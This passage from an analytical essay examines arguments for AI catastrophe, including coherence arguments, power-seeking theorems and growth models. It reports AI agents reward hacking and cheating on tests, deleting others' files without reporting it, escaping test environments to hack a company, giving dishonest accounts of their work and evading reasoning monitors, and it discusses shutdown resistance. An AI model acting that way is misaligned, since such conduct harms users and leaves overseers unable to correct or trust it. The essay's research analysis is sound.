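Bales also doubts that capable AI would make itself completely safe from exploitation. Companies compete fiercely, yet their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. If three directors rank plans X, Y and Z in the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY, two prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Successful companies still use boards, presumably because outsiders seldom get the chance to exploit these preferences or because voting has other advantages.

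An AI would benefit from removing an inconsistency only if somebody knew about it, wanted to exploit it and could offer the necessary trades. That person could also lie to the AI or threaten it, which might work even on a perfect maximiser. Perfect consistency would also require finding the best action across every detailed possibility, which takes more computation than any machine could do, and the AI could use its effort for something more useful, such as understanding the stock market. Bales concludes that the pressure to be competent may push AI towards something like a maximiser, especially in situations it meets often, without making it fully consistent.

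Yudkowsky accepted part of this in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. He granted that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation to achieve, but added that people may be unable to see where a powerful AI falls short of it. Similarly, a chess grandmaster makes mistakes, but a beginner would be foolish to rely on finding them. This is a good reason not to count on outwitting an inconsistent AI, but it doesn't establish what the AI would be trying to do.

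### Every behaviour maximises something

Even if someone proved that capable AI will maximise expected utility, we might learn nothing about what it will do. Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* argues that any behaviour is consistent with maximising some utility function. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* constructs such a function by assigning the agent's actual history a higher utility than every other possible history. For example, a robot that twitches at random maximises a function that gives 1 to its exact series of twitches and 0 to everything else. This robot has no use for money or allies, and it won't resist being switched off.

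Thornley's claim that a capable agent needn't be a maximiser is compatible with Shah's claim that every agent is one, because they include different things in an "outcome". If outcomes are things like owning an egg, the axioms rule out some behaviour, and Thornley's agent violates them without losing anything. If an outcome includes the whole history of how the agent got there, every agent can satisfy the axioms. Even the stamp program could count as maximising a utility function that favours going round in circles. Knowing that an AI satisfies the axioms in this sense therefore doesn't help us predict anything.

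To predict power-seeking, we have to add the assumption that the AI cares mainly about the future state of the world and much less about how it gets there. There are decent reasons to expect this. Developers often train AI by scoring results, and such training would tend to eliminate a system that wasted resources going round in circles. Customers also want AI agents for jobs where they know what result they want but not how to get it. But these are claims about training and demand, and their truth doesn't depend on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Shah thought that people would probably build goal-directed systems, but he objected to the idea that the theorem showed they must.

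### Pressure towards consistency

Katja Grace defended a more modest conclusion in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She held that the arguments show a pressure on AI systems toward goal-directed behavior, even if they don't show where it will end. The pressure comes from the waste that Omohundro had pointed out.

This is easiest to see in long projects. Suppose an AI manages the construction of a railway. It pays £900 to save an hour on one site and refuses to pay £150 to save an hour on another. If it reversed both decisions, it would save £750 and finish at the same time. An AI that kept making corrections like this would end up trading money against time at nearly the same rate everywhere, as a maximiser would. This is a good argument that competent long-range planners come to resemble maximisers, and it doesn't depend on a dealer who is out to exploit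 them.

However, the corrections only make the AI better at pursuing the aims it already has. If it also refuses to endanger workers, it has little reason to drop that refusal for the sake of efficiency. A businesswoman can run a company very well without deciding how much money would justify a murder. We could describe her as maximising a utility function in which murder has an enormous negative value, but that wouldn't make her any more dangerous.

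The pressure towards consistency may also be weak or misdirected. In a later essay, *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) imagined an agent that prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value the two equally, but its preferences are still circular. Grace guessed that such failed repairs would be less common than successful ones. But how quickly a particular system would become more consistent, and how consistent it would have to be before it was dangerous, are empirical questions.

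### From useful to catastrophic

The last step of the argument, from maximising utility to seeking power, combines claims of very different strength. Thorstad separates three of them:

- Power would help agents with many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
- Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

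More money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Anyone who argues for catastrophe has to show that an AI would lack such scruples, or that its other aims would outweigh them. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom's version of the claim that power helps with many goals needs an account of what it means for something to promote a goal.

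### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which appeared in its conference version in 2021, tried to settle part of the question by proof. They used a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states. Each state *s* has a reward *R(s)*, and a reward *t* steps ahead counts for γᵗ times its full value, where γ is a number below 1. *V\*(s)* is the highest total the agent can earn from *s* onwards. They defined the power of a state as

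Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

where E is the average over the reward functions that the agent might have. A state has high power if an agent there could do well on many different reward functions. Subtracting *R(s)* leaves out the reward for simply being there, and the fraction stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Turner and colleagues proved that if the options available from one state include a copy of those available from another, the first state has at least as much power on "most" reward functions. Under some further conditions, moving towards more options is also optimal on "most" of them. "Most" here means that if we shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffles favour having more options as favour having fewer.

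For example, a robot can either switch itself off for good or enter a hall and settle permanently in one of three rooms. The four final states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the robot is so patient that only the final state matters. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards. Being off has the highest reward in six of them, and one of the rooms has it in the other 18, so entering the hall is optimal in three-quarters of cases. With 99 rooms, it would be optimal in 99 per cent of cases.

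The 2019 theorems guaranteed only that at least half of shuffles favour the choice with more options, however many extra options it offers. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli showed that more options can strengthen the tendency. In one small environment, they raised the guaranteed share of shuffles that favour avoiding shutdown from at least half to at least three-quarters. They suggested that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best to die immediately.

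These theorems are about agents that always act optimally. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), defended optimal behaviour as a reasonable formal model of high intelligence, and a later chapter extended the theory to learned behaviour. Turner eventually agreed with a critic that it had been a mistake to think in terms of optimal behaviour at all. Evolution shaped people to have descendants, but nobody predicts human behaviour by working out which possible brain would produce the most descendants.

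The results also depend on how the model represents shutdown. Thorstad replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 100 states in which the robot could settle and the hall still has three rooms, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 100 out of 103 cases, or about 97 per cent. If the theorems predicted how real agents behave, we could make AI safe by giving it many such harmless states to settle in. But if we think a real agent would treat those states as much the same, we can't predict that it will avoid shutdown just because being off is a single state.

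In the model, "power" means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so even an AI that wanted to save the whales would seek it. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but didn't prove, that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. They did show that, for many aims, an agent can achieve more if it keeps its options open, and shutdown removes those options. An AI with a long-term aim therefore has a reason to avoid shutdown, though its other motives may be stronger.

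### What follows from knowing nothing about an AI's goals

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to study instrumental convergence in *Instrumental Divergence*. According to Thorstad, Gallow put three constraints on what we may assume about an AI's desires and found few convergent goals under them. Gallow did find some tendency to keep options open. But disempowering humanity might close options, for example by leaving the AI with fewer agents to interact with. An AI that prefers to have options also needn't do everything possible to secure them.

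Bales and colleagues object that these negative results assume an AI's desires are a random sample from all possible desires, whereas designers, training material and technical limits will shape the desires of real systems. The relevant question is whether power would help with the goals those systems have, which may not be typical of goals in general.

More information about AI could strengthen the case for danger as well as weaken it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics of their own argument for AI risk, note that Gallow's result applies when we know nothing about an AI's goals, and they suggest adding assumptions about its surroundings. If people keep destroying AIs and replacing them with better models, take the products of their work and frustrate most of their goals, an AI's desire for self-preservation becomes more likely to end in catastrophe. This doesn't show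 that catastrophe is probable, but Cappelen and colleagues only need it to lower the chance that people will succeed in aligning AI by a few percentage points.

### The counting argument and the open window

The power-seeking theorems are formal results similar to a simpler argument that most possible goals would be disastrous if a very powerful AI pursued them, so an AI's goal will probably be disastrous. Garfinkel replied in the 80,000 Hours interview that most possible aeroplanes have an open window. If an aeroplane has 100 windows, each of which could be open or closed in flight, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, and only one has every window closed. Passengers are safe anyway, because engineers don't choose a combination at random.

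A defender can answer that engineers can see whether a window is open, but nobody can yet read an AI's goals reliably. Several goals may also produce the same good behaviour in training. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It also came to value collecting keys, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. This version of the counting argument is better because it counts only the goals that training might plausibly produce.

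An argument that counts harmful goals also needs an estimate of how likely training is to produce each goal. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 possible goals are harmful, but training is 10,000 times as likely to produce the harmless goal as any particular harmful one. The chance of a harmful goal is then 999 / (999 + 10,000), or about 9 per cent. If training were only ten times as likely to produce the harmless goal, the chance would be about 99 per cent. So we can infer very little from the number of harmful goals unless we know how training works. But even a 9 per cent chance would be enough for the weakest version of the core claim.

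Thorstad thinks training usually does better than the counting argument suggests. He could have preferred robbing an old lady, or many other crimes, to helping her across the street, but he doesn't put his preference for helping down to luck. He adds that language models learn from text about nearly every human concern, so they are less likely than a simple game-playing agent to mistake collecting keys for the goal of the game. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused for sensible reasons. The refusal is evidence that the model understands the objection, but weaker evidence of what a future system would do when it had something to gain.

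Turner also came to reject counting arguments. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) criticised the counting argument for deceptive AI, which infers from the number of possible deceptive systems that training will probably produce one. Turner thought this argument gave essentially no evidence that today's training methods will eventually become unsafe. Turner also argued that early texts, including *Superintelligence*, had misunderstood reinforcement learning. Modern training uses reward to adjust a system, and it doesn't follow that the system will want the reward.

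### The weakest premise that still yields danger

Grace's 2022 essay separates kinds of goal-directedness that the classic argument treats as one. A utility maximiser takes every opportunity that serves its goal. A "pseudo-agent" pushes towards a goal without judging everything on one consistent scale. Since nothing can compute perfect maximisation, people and all other real goal-directed things are pseudo-agents at best. A "weak pseudo-agent" is even less consistent than a person. It might tidy a house by following thousands of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north", without ever looking for a new way to tidy it.

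Grace doubts that the market will demand strict utility maximisers. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways. If systems close to maximisers cause nasty surprises, users have a reason to choose less extreme ones. An AI that worked to make Walmart profitable could plan and forecast like a good executive without building nanotechnology to control customers' brains. Even a true maximiser would be dangerous only if it cared enough about the distant future. For example, a player that only wants to win its current timed chess game has no reason to spend that time getting rich.

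A takeover doesn't require a maximiser, although a house-tidying machine made of reflexes won't plan one. It would be enough for a very capable AI, or many of them, to pursue some result over a long period, find ways around obstacles, treat human correction as one of those obstacles, and have no sufficiently strong objection to taking control. Dictators have done all of this despite having inconsistent preferences. Grace thinks people already resemble maximisers closely enough to be alarming, and Bales and colleagues point out that people have threatened large parts of humanity in the past.

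Such systems might exist simply because people ask for them. Turner doesn't believe that language models will become an existential threat without anyone giving them a large-scale task, but in the same post he worries about people turning AIs into agents and instructing them to carry out large projects. Bales and colleagues mention that people might even give AI power-seeking goals on purpose. But they also cite the engineer Eric Drexler, who argues that building advanced AI without goals of this kind is both possible and desirable.

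Catastrophe is less certain if a capable AI need not maximise a utility function. If an AI's utility always increases with the resources it controls, almost any difference between its goal and ours puts it in conflict with us over all of them. A planner with several aims might decide it had enough resources, or keep a rule against killing even when breaking it would help. To argue that such a planner would be dangerous, defenders of the core claim need evidence about the aims and restraints that real AI systems acquire in training.

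## What experiments on AI models show about goals and misbehaviour

Researchers have begun to test the aims and restraints of AI systems. Some experiments test whether a language model's choices fit a utility function. Others record what AI agents (language models that use software tools to work on their own) do when breaking a rule would help them finish a task. Both kinds matter because a system that is nothing like a maximiser could still do great harm.

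### Preferences that fit one scale

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed a model two descriptions at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question repeatedly, and with the options in both orders because a model may favour whichever comes first.

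They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. In their statistical model, each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the language model picks *x* over *y* is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the gap in utility into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, *x* should win about 84 per cent of the time. If no set of utilities predicts the answers well, the preferences are not coherent.

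A utility function fitted the preferences of larger, more capable models better. These models answered more decisively, and their preferences, unlike the stamp-collecting program's, seldom formed cycles. For the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled sets of three options produced a cycle, whereas random preferences would produce one in a quarter of them. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

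This result is more informative than Shah's point that any behaviour maximises some utility function, because Mazeika and colleagues tested how well the utilities predicted a model's choices. A function that only lists what a robot has done predicts nothing. If the trend continues, stronger models' preferences should fit a single scale even more closely.

But an AI can rank outcomes consistently without working to bring the best one about. The models only had to answer "A" or, for the open questions, write text. The forced choice can also hide the preferential gaps that Thornley described. Someone who has to choose between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album may choose the same one every time, even with no preference between them. To detect a gap, an experimenter would have to find a pair on which the model wavers, improve one option slightly, and see whether the model still wavers.

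Some of the preferences were troubling. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models also gave lower utility to futures in which their own preferences had been reversed, although Mazeika and colleagues said this did not show that present models actively resist such changes. But larger models tended to dislike outcomes in which an AI gains power by force, with some exceptions. Most models moderately favoured outcomes that gave an AI power without coercion, and this tendency did not change with size. More consistent models did not favour either kind of power more strongly, although the classic argument links consistency to power-seeking.

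### Errors that fit no goal

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied mistakes instead of preferences. They wanted to know whether a model that fails does so in the same way each time, as it would if it were pursuing the wrong goal, or unpredictably. They split its error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance.

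Suppose a man who weighs 70 kilograms steps on a scale that always shows 72. Its squared bias is 4 and its variance is 0, so its error-incoherence is 0. Another scale shows 68 half the time and 72 the other half. Its bias is 0 and its variance is 4, so its error-incoherence is 1. Both scales have an average squared error of 4, but only the first is always wrong in the same direction. An AI with a misaligned goal should make errors like those of the first scale.

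Hägele and colleagues gave several models the same science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually at least 30 times each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This wasn't only because hard questions take longer, since longer attempts at the same question were also less consistent, with about the same accuracy. Anthropic's Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time it was asked about being disconnected.

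Model size had mixed effects. In the Qwen3 family, larger models erred more consistently on easy questions and less consistently on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

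Hägele and colleagues predicted from these results that advanced AI's failures at long, difficult tasks will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That would count against the paperclip story, though industrial accidents can also kill many people.

Error-incoherence is variance's share of total error, however, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If a scale's squared bias falls from 4 to 1 and its variance from 4 to 2, its total error falls from 8 to 3, but its error-incoherence rises from 50 to 67 per cent. Similarly, a stronger model could score as more incoherent and still be better at achieving any goal, including a bad one. Averaging several answers also reduced variance without affecting bias. Hägele and colleagues pointed out that an agent usually can't average its actions in the world, because it can't undo them, but it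 could compare several plans before acting.

They also stated a more important limit, which was that their tasks had clear right answers and the training had, they thought, rewarded roughly what the developers wanted. They worried that when developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias would come to dominate as models become more capable, because the other sources of error would shrink. The boat-race program that circled for points made this kind of error, since it did what the reward encouraged.

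The two studies' findings are compatible. Mazeika and colleagues mostly asked for one-letter answers to short questions, and Hägele and colleagues found that larger models become more consistent on easy questions. A model could have a stable ranking of outcomes and still become inconsistent partway through a long task. Researchers could test this further by giving a model the same long project many times and checking whether its departures from the instructions serve the same goal. Using newer models would also help, since both studies tested systems that are now well behind the best.

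### How often agents cheat

Reward hacking means satisfying the checks on a task while defeating its purpose. Any system that finds a shortcut and takes it can do this, even if it isn't a utility maximiser. The security company Gray Swan measures how often agents reward hack on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

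Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists more results from the same test.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
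| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These figures show that modern models differ enormously in how often they cheat. One of the strongest models cheated least, which would be hard to explain if capable AI inevitably disregarded what people wanted. The figures don't measure how often agents cheat in everyday use, because Gray Swan wrote the scenarios to test for cheating.

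The UK government's AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion from its cybersecurity tests. It counted an agent as cheating if it went outside the scope of the task or did something the rules explicitly prohibited, and it didn't prompt any model to cheat. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the institute ran each model 475 times. Three successive OpenAI models cheated at rates of 14.1, 11.4 and 12.6 per cent, with no clear trend. The Decoder reported that the institute thought training techniques, and "not just raw capability", substantially shaped cheating.

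Two findings make cheating on tests more worrying, though it is still far from taking over the world. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that the institute's models often failed to admit afterwards that they had cheated, and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour, which would fit Amodei's idea that models take on personas. If this happens generally, a company that ignores harmless shortcuts in training could end up with a system that misbehaves in ways nobody rewarded.

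The most serious incident so far happened in July 2026, when a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents worked around obstacles, including other people's security, just to get a better score. There is much less evidence that current agents keep pursuing an unapproved aim from one task to the next, or that they would take lasting control if they had the chance. A takeover would probably require both.

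### Did small failures come first?

Garfinkel said in his 2020 interview that he expected lesser failures to appear before disastrous ones. Critics of the classic scenario had good reason to predict this, since gradual progress should produce weak systems that misbehave before it produces powerful ones. The treacherous turn that Bostrom feared would come without such warnings.

Lesser failures have appeared. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists 44 cases in its catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, including 25 that involved both overreach and deception. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta also saw agents escape from test environments, and that the British institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in its cyber tests, including attempts to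 create fake identities online.

*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects many more complaints, though less serious ones. Its 3,607 user reports are unverified. An AI classifier rated about 79 per cent as causing no damage or a recoverable loss, 17 per cent as costly to repair, and 3.4 per cent as irreversible or critical. This is roughly the pattern Garfinkel's prediction implies, with many small failures, few severe ones and no catastrophe.

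People have repeatedly caught weaker AIs deceiving them, as Adamczewski had noted they presumably would if progress was gradual. This counts against the version of the classic scenario in which the first AI that tries to deceive anyone is already too capable to stop. But the same incidents make misalignment look more likely, because they show that systems acquire unwanted tendencies from the methods companies actually use. Someone who takes both points into account could reasonably end up with about the same estimate of the risk as before.

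The evidence is also unavoidably incomplete, because METR can list only the incidents that somebody noticed. Its catalogue would omit an agent that hid its behaviour well. Small failures today do not guarantee a medium-sized failure before a very large one. A company that has seen agents cheat on tests for years may still get no useful practice before it faces the first system that could completely evade control.

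### Whether the warnings led to fixes

Seeing a failure helps only if people act on it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, isolated and monitored its systems more strictly, and set stricter alignment standards. It held back some larger training runs for longer, and restarted one on 28 August. It also introduced alignment tests that can block a model before OpenAI's own staff use it.

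A month later OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Zeff (2026), in the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, wrote that internal tests had found it worse than its predecessor in two ways. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it continued with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The next Astra model, GPT-6.2, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test.

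This is close to what Shah had hoped for. The tests caught a fault before release, the company accepted a commercial cost, and the successor did well on a related measure. But progress was not steady, since GPT-6.1 Astra had got worse after a summer in which OpenAI paid unusual attention to alignment. The decision also depended on one company's judgment. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's pause with Anthropic's position that its own safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down.

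Shah had expected people to disagree about whether such fixes would last. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tried the quickest fix, telling the model not to cheat. He gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks with no warning, with a simple instruction to solve the task legitimately, and with a detailed list of prohibited behaviour and a threat of automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instruction, and the instructions increased cheating in four. Some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the systems that ran the test.

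A prompt can remove most of the cheating and still leave a serious problem, because the model may look for a shortcut that the prompt doesn't mention. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) tests for this by planting loopholes in programming tasks and automatically detecting whether an agent has used one. Researchers can then check whether a warning about known tricks also prevents unfamiliar ones.

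Automatic detection may become more important. GPT-6 Astra, which came out before the cancelled model, respected safety restrictions more often than its predecessor, but eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that its written reasoning had become less useful for monitoring. Under adversarial conditions, it could sometimes evade the monitors. When researchers rely on a model's reasoning to catch misbehaviour and find less of it, the model may be misbehaving less, or they may be missing more. The optimistic case for gradual progress holds only if the decline comes mainly from better behaviour.

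### Washoe, Nim and the language of scheming

In the 1960s and 1970s, several psychologists thought they had taught apes to use language. A chimpanzee named Washoe, who had learned 132 signs, saw a swan and signed "water bird". The excitement faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim. Nim's longest sequence was 16 signs asking for an orange, and Terrace found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the right signs.

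In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argued that research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, was repeating these mistakes. They work at the British institute that later published the cheating rates. They said much of the evidence was anecdotal, studies often lacked hypotheses and control conditions, nobody had a clear theory of what would count as scheming, and researchers described the results in exaggerated terms.

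In a famous anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker through an odd-jobs website and lied to him by claiming to be blind. Summerfield and colleagues pointed out that a researcher had suggested the website and done the browsing. In another experiment, models gave wrong answers to dangerous questions after researchers told them to. The researchers treated this as a warning that AI might hide its abilities, but we would also expect it from a model that follows instructions.

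Many experiments give a model two conflicting instructions, such as to finish a set of problems no matter what and to shut itself down. If the model sometimes carries on, the result looks like resistance to shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggested comparing it with a harmless conflict, in which a model has to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. If the model is just as inconsistent about the desserts, the shutdown result is weak evidence of self-preservation. They also doubted that words like "pretending" suit a system that can play many characters, much as an actor can play a gangster without being violent offstage.

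A small chess experiment supports part of this criticism. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra that he was testing its ability to play chess. Astra used a chess program in all 20 games and didn't disclose this in its final answer. When Hoang then defined "your own ability" as what the model could work out through its own reasoning, Astra used the program in none of five games. The original result looks much less like defiance given that a clearer rule was enough to prevent it, although failing to mention the program is still a fault.

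But unclear rules can't explain all the cheating. The models Kouremetis tested still cheated in 8.5 per cent of cases after he had listed what they must not do. He also compared three versions of the instructions, which gave his study the kind of control condition that Summerfield and colleagues wanted. The British institute's cheating study also avoided several of their objections. It reported rates over hundreds of runs, defined cheating by what the agent did rather than what it supposedly intended, and checked its automatic monitor against examples that people had identified. It treated the rates as lower bounds because the monitor could miss some cases.

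### Did inherited assumptions shape the experiments?

Summerfield and colleagues also objected that most papers claiming to find scheming came from a small set of overlapping authors in a "tight-knit community" that expected superhuman AI soon, which created a risk of bias and groupthink. They wanted better evidence because they took the risk of scheming seriously, and they didn't conclude that future models were unlikely to scheme.

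Inherited ideas have influenced what researchers test. Shutdown experiments follow from Omohundro's argument that an AI would protect itself, and Mazeika and colleagues set out to fit a utility function. Someone who looks for a utility function may find an approximate one and give too little thought to other descriptions, such as a collection of habits or roles. Findings of incoherence are open to the same suspicion. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote *The Hot Mess of AI*, had proposed in 2023 that more intelligent things tend to be less coherent. The paper includes his earlier survey, in which people judged the intelligence or coherence of animals, humans, organisations and AI models. Such judgments can easily reflect the respondents' stereotypes.

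It's normal for a theory to suggest an experiment, and this does no harm if the result could have gone against the theory. For example, the preferences of large models could have been full of cycles, and they turned out to weigh against coercive power, contrary to what a believer in the classic scenario might have expected. A story in which blackmail is the only way for a model to reach its goal is a poorer test, because the setup rules out most other results. Such experiments can show that a model is capable of blackmail, but they are weak evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use.

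Some of the newer evidence also comes from people who expected AI models to behave well or had an interest in finding that they did. OpenAI had a commercial reason to find GPT-6.1 Astra safe enough to sell. A programmer who complains online that an agent deleted the wrong files may never have heard of instrumental convergence. Such complaints can be mistaken, and a company can gain a reputation for caution by cancelling a release, but deference to Bostrom or Yudkowsky is unlikely to explain either.

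## Growth models and measurements of how fast AI could advance

How much time people would have to fix failures like these depends on how fast AI improves. Arguments about speed often mix up three claims:

- Sudden jump: one system lands far above the earlier trend, and nobody has seen anything nearly as capable before.
- Fast continuous progress: AI goes from roughly human level to vastly superhuman in months or a few years, through a series of intermediate systems.
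- Slow progress: the same passage takes decades.

Bostrom classifies takeoffs only by duration. A fast takeoff lasts days or less, a moderate one lasts months or years, and a slow one lasts decades or centuries. An eight-month takeoff is therefore moderate on his scale, although most people writing in 2026 would call it fast.

### Christiano's test

Christiano's 2018 post *Takeoff speeds* defines takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. At 3 per cent growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19 per cent a year, so even a slow takeoff would transform the economy very quickly.

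Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought very powerful AI would probably come before incredibly powerful AI. The earlier systems might not double output in a year, but they might raise it by 50 per cent. He thought the gap between the two stages was more likely to be years than months.

A comment under *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, apparently by Christiano, gives a simple model in which AI output is added to human output. Takeoff counts as slow if the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Suppose people produce 100 units a year and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling comes when AI output rises from 100 to 300, taking the total from 200 to 400. Four years before that doubling starts, AI produces only about 1 unit, so the total roughly doubles over those four years, and ordinary human growth takes it past double. Takeoff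 therefore barely counts as slow. If AI output grew tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling would start when AI produced only 12.5 units, and there would be no earlier four-year doubling. The commenter had once put the probability of a fast takeoff by this test at 30 per cent and now put it at 40 to 50 per cent.

*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objects to measuring takeoff by economic output, partly because companies need time to put a new system to work. An AI might be able to break into most of the world's computers while output was still growing at 3 per cent. A takeoff could also count as fast on Christiano's test even if capability had climbed smoothly, because the economy reacted late.

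### How often technologies have jumped

How often other technologies have jumped is relevant to anyone who expects a jump in AI. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes an AI Impacts study of 38 technological trends. The study measured a jump by how many years the earlier trend would have taken to make the same progress. Ten events clearly brought more than a century of progress at once.

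Nuclear weapons were one of them. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half as effective as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as effective. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as effective as TNT. If explosives had kept doubling twice every thousand years, they would have reached that level in about the year 7500.

Of the trends, 32 per cent had at least one jump of this size. This is at best an upper limit for technology in general, because the researchers had picked trends where they suspected a jump. Even so, Grace found jumps more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

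On average, a trend in the study had about a 0.1 per cent chance of a large jump in any given year, or about 1 per cent over a decade. But large jumps accounted for about 14 per cent of all the progress in the trends. If AI is about to make a century's worth of progress in ten years, the 14 per cent figure is probably the better guide to its odds of a large jump.

Some jumps happened because a technology that had been improving steadily passed a threshold. Planes got faster for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because they couldn't fly that far. When Alcock and Brown made the first non-stop flight across it in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace thought people could have predicted a similar jump, made by intercontinental missiles, from how quickly rockets were improving. AI could pass such a threshold too, for example when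 it no longer needs people for any step of AI research.

Neither of the two AI trends in the study had a substantial jump, though two cases are too few to support a firm conclusion. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a result four years ahead of the trend stood out. AlexNet, the neural network that made deep learning famous in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend in image recognition.

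Sharp changes in the rate of progress were more common than large jumps. Grace found them in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump of some size. Some economic models also predict a lasting change in the rate of progress if AI takes over AI research.

### When automated research speeds up and when it fades

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, models what would happen if AI did all the work of improving AI software while the number of computer chips stayed the same. Better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would improve the software further. But the easiest improvements come first, so each one takes more work than the last.

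Forethought illustrates this with an AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AIs. Whether progress then accelerates or fades depends on how many papers each further doubling takes. In the table, that number triples with each doubling when progress fades and rises by half when it accelerates.

| Doubling | AIs at work | Papers needed if progress fades | Months | Papers needed if progress accelerates | Months |
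|---|---|---|---|---|---|
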